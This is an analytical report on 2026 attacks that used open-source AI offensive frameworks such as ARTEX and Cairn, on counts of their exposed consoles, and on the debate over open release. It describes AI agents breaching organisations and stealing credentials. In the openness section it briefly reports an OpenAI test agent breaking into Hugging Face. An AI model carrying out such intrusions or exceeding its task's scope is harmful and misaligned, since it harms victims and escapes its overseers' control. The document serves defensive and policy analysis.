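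It may also be getting harder to judge an intruder's skill from the intrusion. Anthropic (2026) reported in September that individuals were sustaining campaigns against several victims at once, which would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier, and that sophistication no longer reliably indicated who was behind an attack. If that is right, an investigator who has only the victim's records may be unable to distinguish a beginner with a good agent from an expert. The attacker's own logs would usually show which it was, but investigators rarely obtain them when the attacker is careful.

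## Reported attacks using open-source offensive frameworks

Attackers who use Hermes Agent or Claude Code have to adapt a general assistant for hacking. During 2026, more attackers began using frameworks that already include tools for breaking into networks. Developers had published these frameworks for penetration testing, so attacks that use them are more direct evidence of whether open release has helped intruders.

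### Five frameworks for security testing

In *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks*, an alert issued on 1 December 2026, CISA names five open-source offensive frameworks: ARTEX, Cairn, PentAGI, HexStrike and CyberStrikeAI. CISA says it has responded to "numerous incidents" involving such frameworks in federal agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure. The alert doesn't include the number of incidents or the framework the attackers used in each.

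The public evidence is much stronger for some of the five than for others. According to Cisco Talos' *ARTEX and beyond* (2026), HexStrike works with agents that people may already have, such as Claude Code. CISA's alert shows that attackers have used HexStrike but does not link it to any particular campaign. PentAGI, a complete system with its own web page for following an agent's work, was the basis for the CARLIY0S group's attacks on banks. Matthews' *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* (2026) reports that Google has also seen attackers use a tool based on PentAGI to scan organisations across Asia. The scans show which organisations interested the attackers, but not whether the attackers got into any of them.

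Investigators have published much more about the other three, especially ARTEX.

### ARTEX

A developer using the name "Autumn-27" published ARTEX in July 2026, according to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026). Greig (2026), in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'*, dates the release to August and identifies the developer as Li Puhua, a Chinese cybersecurity engineer. The developer said ARTEX was for authorised testing within an agreed scope. Attackers were using it by August at the latest. On 8 October the developer acknowledged the abuse, denied responsibility for other people's crimes and withdrew the code, but copies remained available.

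According to the FBI's overview of 13 November, an ARTEX user states a goal in plain language, and agents turn it into commands and carry them out with little further help. ARTEX has no model of its own, so users connect it to an outside one, such as Claude, GPT, DeepSeek, GLM, Grok or Kimi. Chinese models were the most common on the attackers' systems that investigators have examined, with DeepSeek's Flash models well ahead of the rest. The FBI attributes this to their ability, low price and lack of visible safeguards against such use.

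The FBI singles out two campaigns. In one, financially motivated attackers stole personal information about roughly 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. On 7 October, the day before the developer withdrew ARTEX, the US security company CrowdStrike had described a campaign against the country's financial sector in *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026). CrowdStrike did not know who was responsible.

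The other campaign affected customers of ConnectWise, which makes software for managing other companies' computers. Attackers compromised its cloud backup service, which the FBI says "enabled access" to more than 2,250 downstream customers. This does not necessarily mean that the attackers entered every customer's systems or took data from them all. Microsoft attributed the attack to Chinese state-backed hackers, according to Greig.

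Some ARTEX intrusions went from initial targeting to privileged access (a high level of control over the victim's systems) in under three hours. This figure covers only the fastest cases and excludes any earlier work by the attackers, such as collecting information about the target.

On 5 December the FBI published a second notice, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026). US agencies used "super intelligence", or SI, to mean AI in their notices of late 2026, without implying that the systems were more intelligent than people. The notice describes ARTEX as one example of a broader shift towards largely automated attacks. Since at least October, the targets of these attacks have included government and law enforcement. The FBI acknowledges that other agent software can leave some of the same signs as ARTEX, so victims may blame ARTEX for attacks that used something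 else. They may also fail to recognise ARTEX when attackers have modified it.

### Vapor Panda's 200 targets

An espionage group that CrowdStrike calls Vapor Panda and links to China began using ARTEX on 17 October, nine days after the developer withdrew it. CrowdStrike recovered records of the agents' work because the attackers' server was intermittently open to outsiders. It published its findings on 29 October in *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026).

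Zeljka Zorz (2026) reports in *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* that the group used a single ARTEX server over 11 days against more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries, including foreign ministries, telecom providers, and US defence and semiconductor companies. CrowdStrike confirmed that the attackers had been active inside nine organisations and saw them try to obtain working logins at 12 or more others.

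The nine confirmed breaches are less than 5% of the 200 targets, but CrowdStrike could see only part of the campaign, so there may have been more. According to Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026), CrowdStrike reports extensive intrusions at the foreign ministries of two Latin American countries and a compromised interior ministry in the Middle East, but calls the breach of a third Latin American foreign ministry only likely. Its account cites no confirmation from a victim or a government.

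Vapor Panda has been active since 2021, and CrowdStrike believes the group probably used ARTEX to gain more access in less time rather than to take on a new mission, according to KIberblick's *ARTEX* (2026). This was the first time CrowdStrike had seen the group use AI tools, and the group's target list grew at the same time. The campaign is good evidence that ARTEX helped skilled people do more, though CrowdStrike did not publish a comparable count for an 11-day period without ARTEX.

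### Cairn's 25 operations

In *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026), Unit 42 reported attacks that used Cairn, an open-source AI penetration-testing framework. Mirko Zorz reports in *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* (2026) that Chinese-speaking attackers ran 25 operations with Cairn against at least 19 organisations in August and September 2026, and broke into or took data from ten of them. The targets included seven organisations in the semiconductor and advanced-manufacturing supply chain, three in defence or defence policy, and four human rights or civil society groups. Unit 42 has moderate confidence that the attackers were collecting intelligence for China.

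An operation is one run of the framework, not one victim. Unit 42 could not link every operation to a specific target, according to EconoTimes' *Unit 42 Reports AI-Assisted Intrusions at 10 Organizations* (2026). Dividing the 10 breaches by the 25 operations would therefore not give a success rate.

The attackers often typed little more than the target's web domain and a one-line goal. Operations lasted from 20 minutes to more than 50 hours. Unit 42 believes that one person or a small team ran all of them and tried to break into 19 organisations within two weeks. A small team working by hand would have struggled to do that, so Cairn seems to have saved a lot of working time and coordination.

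Some of the results were serious. The framework logged access to more than a million member records at a US teachers' union. The attackers altered a document that members of an industry standards body were using in a live ballot. They also found about 500 user records in a system connected to a defence-policy programme. The record counts come at least partly from the attackers' own logs, and agents sometimes report successes that did not happen, so the counts are less certain than the finding that the attackers got in.

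The agent did most of the work during a run, but the short instruction it received does not mean that the operator was a beginner. The attackers had modified Cairn and added attack capabilities that the public version lacks. For at least one target, they also gave the agent internal information that someone had gathered beforehand. It is unclear how much of the campaign's success depended on the public code and how much on the attackers' additions.

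Unit 42 concludes that the automation increased the volume and coverage of the attacks but not their complexity.

### CyberStrikeAI and the work done by hand

Three investigations show attackers using CyberStrikeAI in different ways. The security company TrendAI found three exposed servers that attackers had used against Japan. On one of them, CyberStrikeAI divided the work among 44 agents, according to The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026). Over a short period in October, it checked at least 19 organisations for weaknesses, at least 16 of them in Japan, and wrote a report on each in the same format. These are not the 19 organisations in Unit 42's Cairn investigation.

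The other two servers belonged to people who relied less on AI and worked without an agent framework. One directed an attack using a language model to help plan it and write tools, and stole email and business and property records. The other, whom TrendAI describes as experienced, used AI only to write tools and scripts, and ran an estimated six or more campaigns between January and October. TrendAI found no evidence that the three cases shared an operator.

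Kaspersky, another security company, investigated a campaign against educational institutions in Africa and Latin America. The attackers broke in manually, surveyed the network for about a day and then did nothing for two weeks. They then installed CyberStrikeAI, which took three to four days to gain control of the most powerful accounts, according to Zeljka Zorz. The agent therefore sped up the later stages, but people had already done the initial work, which many beginners would find hardest.

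In a third case, CyberStrikeAI reached four Amazon cloud accounts over 16 days. Elastic's *CyberStrikeAI hit AWS* highlights a burst of 56 requests in 141 milliseconds. A language model cannot read a result and choose its next action every 2.5 milliseconds, so ordinary code must have sent the requests in a batch, as attack scripts did long before agents existed. The burst is therefore poor evidence of how fast an agent reasons.

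### Targets, attempts and breaches

Headlines about these campaigns often give the largest available number. The table separates organisations that attackers targeted from those where investigators saw activity or confirmed a breach.

| Campaign | Framework | Organisations targeted | Activity reported | Breaches confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vapor Panda, October | ARTEX | More than 200 | Login attempts at 12 or more, besides the breaches | 9 |
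| Unit 42's case, August to September | Cairn | At least 19 | 25 operations | 10 |
| TrendAI's first case, October | CyberStrikeAI | At least 19 | Checks for weaknesses at all 19 | Number not given |

The attackers breached about half of the known targets in Unit 42's case and less than 5% in CrowdStrike's. These rates don't establish that Cairn is more effective than ARTEX, because Unit 42 counted organisations against which the attackers had actually run operations, whereas CrowdStrike's 200 may include some that the agents hardly attacked. The targets, the attackers' preparation and the length of the campaigns also differed.

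The ConnectWise case shows the opposite problem. It involved one compromised supplier and put more than 2,250 organisations at risk. Both counts are correct, but adding either to the table's totals would make the sum meaningless.

*Agentic Attacks* (McCarthy and Ramati, 2026), from the cloud security company Wiz, reported "explosive growth in successful agentic attacks" over about three weeks in November. Wiz had earlier linked nine disclosed incidents at platforms for AI developers to the same trend, and had described attempts by Storm-0940, a group aligned with the Chinese state, to use ARTEX to reach more software companies through their suppliers. The growth may well be real, since several investigators describe it independently. But reported cases would also rise if defenders had become better at recognising agents after the publicity in October.

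### Stolen access to models

Long attacks use a lot of model time. In one Vapor Panda intrusion, ARTEX's planning agents alone read about 1.4 billion tokens, according to Zeljka Zorz. At the prices in the AI Security Institute's tests ($1.19 per 100 million tokens with DeepSeek V4-Pro and about $85 with Claude Opus), that would cost about

$$14 \times \$1.19 \approx \$17 \quad \text{or} \quad 14 \times \$85 = \$1{,}190.$$

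By this estimate, 200 such intrusions would cost an attacker about $3,300 with an inexpensive model and about $238,000 at the Opus price. The estimate leaves out the cost of the agents that carried out the tasks, and actual fees also depend on how much text the provider has cached.

Some attackers run their agents on stolen credentials for AI models, so other people pay for the model use. On 13 November, Amazon reported that separate groups linked to China were using ARTEX, and described one campaign that stole such credentials on a large scale. The agents used the stolen credentials to run the models they needed to find more credentials, Greig reports. In another ARTEX campaign, attackers tried to get past the identity checks of cryptocurrency exchanges.

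Google has found a similar trade, in which criminals steal access to paid AI services and sell it. Some victims faced more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges in a single day, according to Matthews. Stolen access lowers the financial barrier to entry, particularly for the strongest models, which are also the most expensive. It may also make an attacker harder to trace, because the account belongs to someone else. ARTEX makes the theft easier to automate, but attackers can use stolen accounts with any scaffold, so removing ARTEX would not remove the incentive to steal them.

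### Google's exploit_agent

At least one automated attack system did not begin as an open project. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 8 September, describes an attacker, probably after money, who broke into an organisation's cloud systems and then built a team of agents from an AI coding chatbot and written instructions. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) reports that the system stole thousands of credentials in under six hours and dealt with technical problems without an operator. The attacker did not use ARTEX or any of the other four frameworks that CISA names.

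Cybersecurity Dive's account of the same report describes various state-linked and criminal groups building AI into their own attack frameworks. Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026), published on 30 October, a month before CISA's alert, covered public frameworks and used the term "agentic offensive frameworks".

Google's November edition of *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a system that its researchers call exploit_agent, which they found on an exposed server alongside data stolen from victims. It was built to attack organisations that had not yet installed recent security updates, and it did not need a person to direct each step. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, reports that Google believes this is the first cyberattack AI has carried out with nobody involved at any stage of the intrusion. As with the July attack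 on Taiwan's government, whether that is true depends on which human decisions count as involvement.

Google based its link to Russian speakers on the language of comments in the code and did not name a group or state. The operator seemed interested in French websites in media, entertainment and education. Google has not disclosed how many organisations the attackers broke into with exploit_agent.

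Neither Otto nor Matthews indicates that anyone ever published exploit_agent's code. Investigators found it because its operator had left a server open. If the code was always private, rules on open release would not have directly stopped it, although its maker may have learned from public projects or reused parts of them.

This weakens the case that attackers need an open offensive framework, but mainly for those who can build their own. Cisco Talos judges that ARTEX's open release, and the copies that followed, "almost certainly" helped different groups adopt it. That seems right, because apparently unconnected espionage groups and criminals were using the same software within weeks. It is much harder to establish whether those groups would otherwise have built something similar, used Claude Code or kept working by hand.

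Google's November report also describes activity using the open framework Cairn against targets that included a US aerospace organisation, alongside the scanning with a tool based on PentAGI.

### What people still do, and the noise agents make

In the ARTEX and CyberStrikeAI campaigns that CrowdStrike and Kaspersky investigated, people chose the targets and set the goals. The recovered ARTEX records also show that Vapor Panda's operator intervened at decision points. In one case, the operator gave the agent material from earlier leaks about a Greek government body, some of it four years old. An agent given only the organisation's name might not have found this material, and newcomers who download the same framework will rarely have similar material to give it.

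To choose targets, criminals have to know which data they can sell, and spies have to know which ministry holds the information they want. Attackers who use a framework still have to work this out, although they can ask a model for advice.

Agents also generate a lot of activity that security systems can detect. The FBI warns that an ARTEX attack may set off alerts but move so fast that defenders have little time to respond. Google found that the tools leave recognisable traces and that some of their AI-written attacks did not work. *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026) describes campaigns in which agents used standard tools but left distinct traces.

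The frameworks do not yet reliably keep attackers hidden. This matters less to a thief who needs three hours in a network than to a spy who wants to stay for years. Vapor Panda used ARTEX anyway, perhaps because reaching many organisations quickly was worth the risk of exposure at some of them.

### The FBI and CISA on the barrier to entry

In its November overview, the FBI says ARTEX lets people "with minimal technical expertise" conduct complex operations against several targets at once. CISA describes the effect of such frameworks differently. It says they let attackers work at greater speed and scale, with more targets and a wider variety of routes into each one, but do not change attackers' techniques or the weaknesses they target.

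CISA's statement is about working time and coordination. The FBI makes the same points, noting that small groups can now run several campaigns at once, and adds a claim about skill. The FBI also mentions the low cost of DeepSeek's models, but neither statement is mainly about money.

The two statements are compatible. A technique can stay the same while the person using it needs to understand less of it, just as a satnav lets a driver who can't read a map follow an old road. The number of breaches in a given period can be written as

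$$B = N \times k \times p,$$

where $N$ is the number of people able to attack, $k$ is the number of targets each one tries, and $p$ is the share of attempts that succeed. CISA's claim is mostly about $k$, while the FBI's claim about expertise implies that $N$ is rising too.

A surge in attacks does not by itself show that beginners have joined in, because agents can also let existing attackers try more targets. For example, if 100 attackers each try five organisations a month and succeed at 10% of them, they breach 50. If agents let the same people try 50 organisations each, but the success rate falls to 4%, they breach 200.

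The two agencies also rely on different evidence. CISA draws on incidents it has observed and responded to, but publishes no figures. Other investigators' findings support CISA's assessment. Unit 42 saw more attacks but not more complex ones, and TrendAI compares the agents' work to "looking for unlocked doors". John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's Threat Intelligence Group, told Newsweek that attackers are mostly going after "known, unfixed issues".

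However, Google counted 22 exploited zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's maker) in August 2026, up from 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025, according to Otto. AI may have contributed to the increase, but Otto does not link these flaws to ARTEX or similar frameworks. CISA's statement could therefore be right about the frameworks even if other uses of AI are changing which weaknesses attackers exploit.

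The FBI bases its claim about expertise on published reports that it cites. Cisco Talos also says that these frameworks reduce the skill attackers need, and Google warns that they could make attacks more accessible to criminals with limited technical ability. The short instructions in Unit 42's Cairn case make this plausible, because almost anyone could type a domain name and a goal.

But neither campaign the FBI singles out shows a beginner succeeding. Microsoft attributes the ConnectWise attack to state-backed hackers, and CrowdStrike did not know who had attacked the South Korean institutions. In the other cases, Vapor Panda had five years of experience, the Cairn operators had modified their framework, and Kaspersky's attackers broke in manually before using an agent. The low-skilled attacker who breached 14 companies used Claude Code and Codex, not one of CISA's five frameworks.

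Security companies focus heavily on state-backed groups, so they may be missing beginners who attack smaller organisations. The South Korean attacker may also have had little skill. For now, the evidence that offensive frameworks save skilled attackers time is much stronger than the evidence that they turn unskilled people into capable attackers.

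## Counts of tools in use, before and after withdrawal

If offensive frameworks are turning beginners into attackers, the number of people able to attack should be rising. Nobody can count those people directly, but researchers can estimate how many computers run the frameworks. The owners of ARTEX and CyberStrikeAI withdrew their public code in autumn 2026, so the counts also give some idea of what happens to use when a developer tries to withdraw such software.

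### Counting from outside

Anyone who runs ARTEX has to host its console, the web page that controls it. If the page is open to the internet, scanning companies can find it. They contact huge numbers of internet addresses, record what responds and let researchers search the results. Censys released one such service in 2015 to make internet devices easier to study (Durumeric, Clark and colleagues, *Censys*, 2025). ARTEX is easy to spot in these records because even translated and renamed copies keep a recognisable feature of the original page.

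A scan can't find a console behind a firewall or on a private network, so the FBI believes the true number of installations is probably much higher. A scan also can't establish who owns a console. Sizov (2026) reports on the news site InternetUA that Silas Cutler, who wrote Censys' study of ARTEX, said many installations belong to authorised testers. It is unclear why hundreds of installations are open to the internet, since ARTEX doesn't need to be. Exposure is often a mistake, so the counts, like the logs that investigators recover, probably overrepresent careless users.

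Suppose $A$ attackers and $T$ lawful testers each run one installation, and that shares $e_A$ and $e_T$ of them leave the console exposed. The count is then

$$C = e_A A + e_T T.$$

If 400 attackers and 400 testers each ran a console, and half of each group's consoles were exposed, researchers would find 400. If the number of testers then tripled to 1,200, the count would double to 800 with no new attackers. These numbers are invented, but testers and security researchers had good reason to install ARTEX once it was in the news.

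The number of consoles is also a poor guide to the number of attacks. Vapor Panda targeted more than 200 organisations from one ARTEX server, while another owner may have installed the software out of curiosity and never attacked anyone.

### Where the published figures come from

In its November overview, the FBI put the number of exposed ARTEX consoles at over 1,600 early that month, a figure Greig traces to Censys. However, Censys' *ARTEX: Agentic Asbestos* (2026), published on 5 November and revised four days later, gives 1,465 host computers. The difference is too small to matter much. Censys may have changed its figure, or the higher number may count consoles rather than computers, since one computer can run several.

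Sizov reports that more than 800 of the installations Censys found did not require a password. A stranger could have used one to start an attack without installing ARTEX. Censys' data also suggested that the attacker who targeted South Korea's financial sector had left their own installation publicly exposed.

TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online* reports that at least a tenth of the exposed copies appeared alongside other malicious tools. A tenth of Censys' count would be about 150 computers. The number used by criminals could be lower, because lawful penetration testers use many of the same tools. Poireault (2026), in *ARTEX Offensive AI Tool Activity Far Exceeds Reported Campaigns*, takes the Censys study as a sign that ARTEX could be spreading far beyond the known campaigns. The software probably is spreading that far, but a count of installations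 cannot show that attacks are too.

The much larger figure of 8,427 comes from the security company Intezer, which searched records from another scanning service, Validin. According to The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026), Intezer counted every internet address where an ARTEX console appeared between 1 June and 24 November. The total therefore includes consoles that ran for only a day, and it counts a console twice if it moved to a new address. About 4,200 consoles, half the total, were online in the final week.

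Most of the gap between the FBI's 1,600 and Intezer's 8,427 comes from the method of counting. Together the figures would suggest fivefold growth in three weeks, but neither source measured such growth. After the withdrawal, Intezer found about 1,100 new addresses per week. At that rate, its running total would already have reached about 5,200 when Censys published its count of 1,465.

Shadowserver, a non-profit organisation that scans the internet for security problems, has since started a third count. Its *Agentic AI Attack Frameworks in the Wild* (2026), published on 25 November, announced daily scans for 15 offensive frameworks. Abdullahi (2026), in *Shadowserver Finds 4,000+ Exposed AI Hacking Tool Instances*, puts the total at about 4,200. The match with Intezer's final week is probably a coincidence, since Intezer's 4,200 covers only ARTEX. A weekly count also includes consoles online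 for only a day or two, so it should be higher than a daily count of the same software.

Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre said in November that the number of AI agents reachable over the internet had "almost doubled" since October, according to The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026). This refers to AI agents in general rather than to ARTEX, and The Hacker News gives no starting or final number. The centre has confirmed only five attacks involving AI agents, according to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026). The real number of attacks could be much higher, but confirmed attacks measure harm more directly than the growth in reachable agents.

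| Who counted | What they counted | When | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Censys | Computers with an exposed ARTEX console | Early November | 1,465 (over 1,600 consoles in the FBI's version) |
| Intezer | Addresses where an ARTEX console ever appeared | 1 June to 24 November | 8,427 |
| Intezer | ARTEX consoles online during one week | Week to 24 November | About 4,200 |
| Shadowserver | Exposed installations of offensive frameworks | Late November | About 4,200 |
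| Swiss cyber agency | AI agents reachable online | October to November | Almost doubled |

Only Intezer's count covers the months both before and after ARTEX's withdrawal.

### ARTEX after 8 October

ARTEX's developer, Autumn-27, removed the code from GitHub. In a statement there, the developer called malicious use "entirely counter to my original intent" and promised to stop updating ARTEX and make it closed source (Cox, *‘The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere’*, 2026).

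By then other people had copies. An English translation appeared on GitHub the same day, and Cox spoke to several people offering ARTEX to anyone who wanted it. The FBI says ARTEX also remained available through forks, archived copies and a commercial version.

The copies soon drew more interest than the original. The FBI estimates that the original project collected 1,500 to 2,000 stars, GitHub's version of a bookmark, in its first ten weeks. The English translation had nearly 18,500 stars and more than 6,900 forks by 24 November, less than seven weeks after it appeared. On 20 November people were making a new fork about every two minutes, a rate of roughly 720 a day.

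Forks and stars are still weak evidence of use. Of the consoles whose page title Intezer could read, 80% ran a Chinese version of ARTEX, 19% an English one and about 1% a Korean one. If the other consoles split the same way, about 1,600 of Intezer's total ran in English, while the English translation had more than four times that many forks. Some forks may have led to hidden installations, but many were probably only saved copies.

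The same percentages imply that about 6,700 consoles ran a Chinese version. Only 831 consoles in any language appeared before the withdrawal, so at least about 5,900 of the Chinese ones must have appeared afterwards. The English translation cannot explain most of the growth. Either Chinese copies were also easy to find, or many people had saved the code before 8 October and installed it later. A console's language may differ from its owner's, so these figures don't establish how many users were in China.

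Half of the consoles were reachable for eight days or less, and 1,458 stayed reachable for at least 30 days. An owner whose console disappeared early may have given up, finished a job, moved to another address or closed off the console. Both figures understate how long people keep using ARTEX, because Intezer's data ended before any console that first appeared after 25 October could reach 30 days.

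### Did the withdrawal speed up the spread?

The number of new consoles appearing each week rose from fewer than ten in August to between 900 and 1,300 after the withdrawal. The Hacker News says the withdrawal backfired, but the timing of the early growth makes that hard to establish.

If as few consoles appeared in July as in August, those two months account for fewer than 90 of the 831 early consoles. That leaves more than 740 that appeared between 1 September and 7 October, an average of at least 140 a week. The weekly rate of new installations therefore increased at least fourteenfold while the original code was still public.

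What would have happened without the withdrawal depends on how that growth would have continued. The middle of August and the middle of the September period are 34 days apart, and the middle of the period after the withdrawal comes 42 days later. If the weekly number had kept rising by the same amount per day, it would have averaged about

$$140 + (140 - 10) \times \frac{42}{34} \approx 300.$$

If it had kept multiplying at the same rate, it would have averaged about

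$$140 \times \left(\frac{140}{10}\right)^{42/34} \approx 3{,}600.$$

The actual average after the withdrawal was about 1,100 installations, nearly four times the first estimate and less than a third of the second. Neither forecast deserves much trust, and the history before the withdrawal is too short to give a good reason to prefer one to the other.

Publicity rose at the same time. CrowdStrike's report on the South Korean attacks came out the day before the withdrawal. Microsoft, Google and CrowdStrike published further warnings in the second half of October, followed by Censys on 5 November and the FBI on 13 November. Criminals could have learned of ARTEX from any of these reports, which also gave defenders a reason to install it for study. The security company ReversingLabs, for instance, examined 184 copies from 11 forks, according to The Hacker News.

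*Internet exposure of AI tools, ICS devices continues to grow* (Geller, 2026) reported a week after the withdrawal that online exposure of AI tools was growing more generally. Part of ARTEX's rise may therefore have come from a wider habit of putting AI software online without protecting it.

The developer withdrew ARTEX in response to reports of abuse, so the withdrawal came when the tool was already becoming notorious and its use was likely to grow. A simple comparison of installations before and after 8 October would therefore make the withdrawal look counterproductive even if it was not.

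The counts show that removing the original did not make ARTEX scarce. More than 7,500 consoles appeared at new addresses in under seven weeks, and even if many of them were moved servers or belonged to lawful testers, a lot of new use would remain. The counts cannot show whether there would have been more or fewer installations if the developer had left the code in place.

### CyberStrikeAI

ThreatBook, a Chinese cybersecurity company, bought CyberStrikeAI in late September. Two months later it discontinued the open-source version because attackers had abused it, and said it had permanently removed the code from GitHub and similar sites. The project page had told users to test only systems they owned or had permission to test.

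An archived copy of the project's GitHub page dated 10 October shows more than 1,300 forks and 7,400 stars. Both numbers may have been higher by the time ThreatBook acted. Independent forks remained available afterwards. CyberStrikeAI had been in circulation since at least March 2026, so people had longer to copy it than they had with ARTEX, which had been public for about three months.

ThreatBook warned users to question the safety of forks. ARTEX users had already faced this problem. The Hacker News reported in November that a copy of ARTEX was circulating with a backdoor, a hidden way into the computers of people who ran it. An experienced programmer may be able to check an unofficial copy, but a beginner usually can't. Withdrawal could therefore make a framework riskier for beginners to use without making it hard to find. The console counts would not show this, since a backdoored copy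 can look the same from outside.

There is no published count of CyberStrikeAI installations after the withdrawal to compare with earlier ones. Intezer's data ended on 24 November, too early to show the effect. Shadowserver's daily scans are better suited to measuring it, because they cover other frameworks that remained public. If $W$ is the number of consoles for the withdrawn framework and $K$ the number for comparable frameworks, the change associated with the withdrawal is

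$$\frac{W_{\text{after}} / W_{\text{before}}}{K_{\text{after}} / K_{\text{before}}}.$$

Suppose the number of CyberStrikeAI consoles rose by 20% in the following month while the number for the other frameworks rose by 50%. The ratio of the two growth factors would be $1.2/1.5 = 0.8$, meaning there would be 20% fewer CyberStrikeAI consoles than if they had grown as fast as the others. Counting only CyberStrikeAI consoles would show a rise and make the withdrawal seem to have failed.

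People who gave up CyberStrikeAI might move to PentAGI or Cairn, which would raise the comparison figure and exaggerate the withdrawal's apparent effect. News of the withdrawal could also attract new users to CyberStrikeAI. The scans began shortly before ThreatBook's decision, so there was little time to measure the earlier trend.

ARTEX would be even harder to match with a comparison group. It is by far the most widely installed framework of its kind by Intezer's method, although it is the newest. The totals for PentAGI and Cairn are too low because both were online before the data began, but The Hacker News does not think this changes the ranking.

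### The models behind the consoles

The FBI reports that DeepSeek's Flash models dominated on attackers' ARTEX installations but gives no percentages. Investigators could examine only the systems they had found, so the ranking may be different among attackers who hide their servers better.

The preference for DeepSeek suggests that many attackers did not need the strongest available model, but a stronger model could still help them considerably. They may avoid Claude and GPT because Anthropic and OpenAI can refuse requests or close accounts, rather than because DeepSeek's models are good enough.

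Withdrawing ARTEX did not restrict these models. Someone who lost access to the original code could still connect the same DeepSeek model to a copy, to Cairn or to a general assistant such as Hermes Agent. An increase in ARTEX consoles cannot be attributed to ARTEX alone, because every useful installation also needs a capable and affordable model.

PentAGI's code was public in 2025, but the big wave of reported attacks came in the second half of 2026. Free offensive frameworks were evidently not enough by themselves, and improvements in inexpensive models are a plausible reason for the change. ARTEX's large lead suggests that its own features or publicity also mattered, since better models alone should have helped the older frameworks about as much. Comparing weekly installations of all five frameworks, especially around the release of a new DeepSeek model, would help separate these explanations.

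### Evidence about who the users are

Italy's cyber response team believes that agents let even attackers "with little structure" achieve results that used to require skilled people. Installation counts can't test that claim, because they don't distinguish a console run by an intelligence service from one run by a beginner following a guide.

Discussions on cybercrime forums could be more informative, since beginners often go there for help. The Cambridge Cybercrime Centre collects posts from these forums and shares them with academic researchers. If many newcomers were adopting offensive frameworks, there would probably be more requests for installation help, more guides, and more offers to set up the software for a fee. Later posts about using the frameworks would be stronger evidence of adoption than a burst of questions after a news story.

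Forum posts are also biased. State-backed groups have little reason to discuss their work there, successful criminals may keep quiet, and people who do post may exaggerate. Researchers using forum posts would probably miss much of the espionage that security companies report, but might notice the small-time offenders those companies overlook. Posts are also dated, so researchers could check whether beginners were already asking about ARTEX in September, when installations began to climb and few people outside the field had heard of it.

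## Arguments for and against open release

ARTEX and CyberStrikeAI both remained available after being withdrawn, so the decision to publish them mattered most. Security professionals were arguing about such decisions long before language models could use tools. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) traces the dispute over tools that serve both attackers and defenders back to the 1990s.

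### The case for openness

Advocates of open release often begin by arguing that it makes security testing more affordable. A small hospital faces some of the same intruders as a bank, but it can't pay specialists to attack its systems every month. *PentestChain* (2026) presents a penetration-testing framework that runs on free AI services. It names under-resourced organisations as the intended beneficiaries and argues that a free test can become routine. The ARTEMIS team gave a similar reason for publishing it. But even with free software, someone has to set up the test, weed out false findings and fix the vulnerabilities, so a hospital without security staff may gain less than the argument suggests.

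Publication also lets outsiders examine a tool. *ARTEX AI Hacking Tool Can Be Hacked* (Jungco, 2026) reports that researchers have found security flaws in ARTEX itself, and defenders can study open code to learn what traces it leaves. But Amazon executives quoted in *Artex and other AI hacking tools are giving government defenders less time* (DiMolfetta, 2026) say attackers can move quickly and blend in even when their tools are recognisable. Attackers can also study open code to see which safeguards to remove. But Happe and colleagues point out that language models can now turn closed programs back into readable code, so secrecy offers less protection than it used to.

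Researchers can check and repeat work more easily when they have the code. *SoK* (2026), a study of a US government contest for automated security systems, uses the competitors' source code and run records as well as their scores.

Finally, advocates doubt that restricting release would deprive attackers of much. *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (Saxe, 2026) argues that a skilled team can already break into almost any organisation and that open-weight models are only a few months behind closed ones. Saxe also argues that defenders outnumber attackers, have more computing power and can check their own software before releasing it, and that stopping the spread of AI capabilities would take an unrealistic degree of cooperation between the US and China. The essay is about models, but much of it applies to frameworks too.

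Saxe also wrote, on 1 July 2026, that AI had not caused the sudden crisis that supporters of restriction seemed to expect. Attackers were using ARTEX by August, which weakens this part of the case but not the claim that attackers have substitutes.

Happe and colleagues describe an incident in which a model's restrictions hindered a defender. An OpenAI agent that was supposed to be solving a test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face wanted to investigate with Anthropic's Opus, but the model's cyber safeguards blocked this, so the company used an open-weight model instead.

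### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

The AI Cyber Challenge, the contest that *SoK* examines, is the strongest practical example of openness. DARPA asked teams to build systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. After the semifinal, DARPA (2024) announced that teams could accept prizes and compete in the final only if they agreed to release their systems as open source.

In the final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, the seven systems found 54 of the 63 flaws that the organisers had planted in 54 million lines of code, and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted. A task cost about $152 on average, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). Four teams published their systems on the day DARPA announced the results. DARPA's director said this would give defenders immediate access. The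 contest's archive, AIxCC, now offers all seven systems, along with the challenges and the infrastructure.

The finalists then looked for flaws in widely used software, and by March 2026 they had found 83 in more than 30 projects, including Android and Linux, Cybersecurity Dive reports. DARPA had offered them prize money for this work, so the figure measures their results rather than what other people did with the published code.

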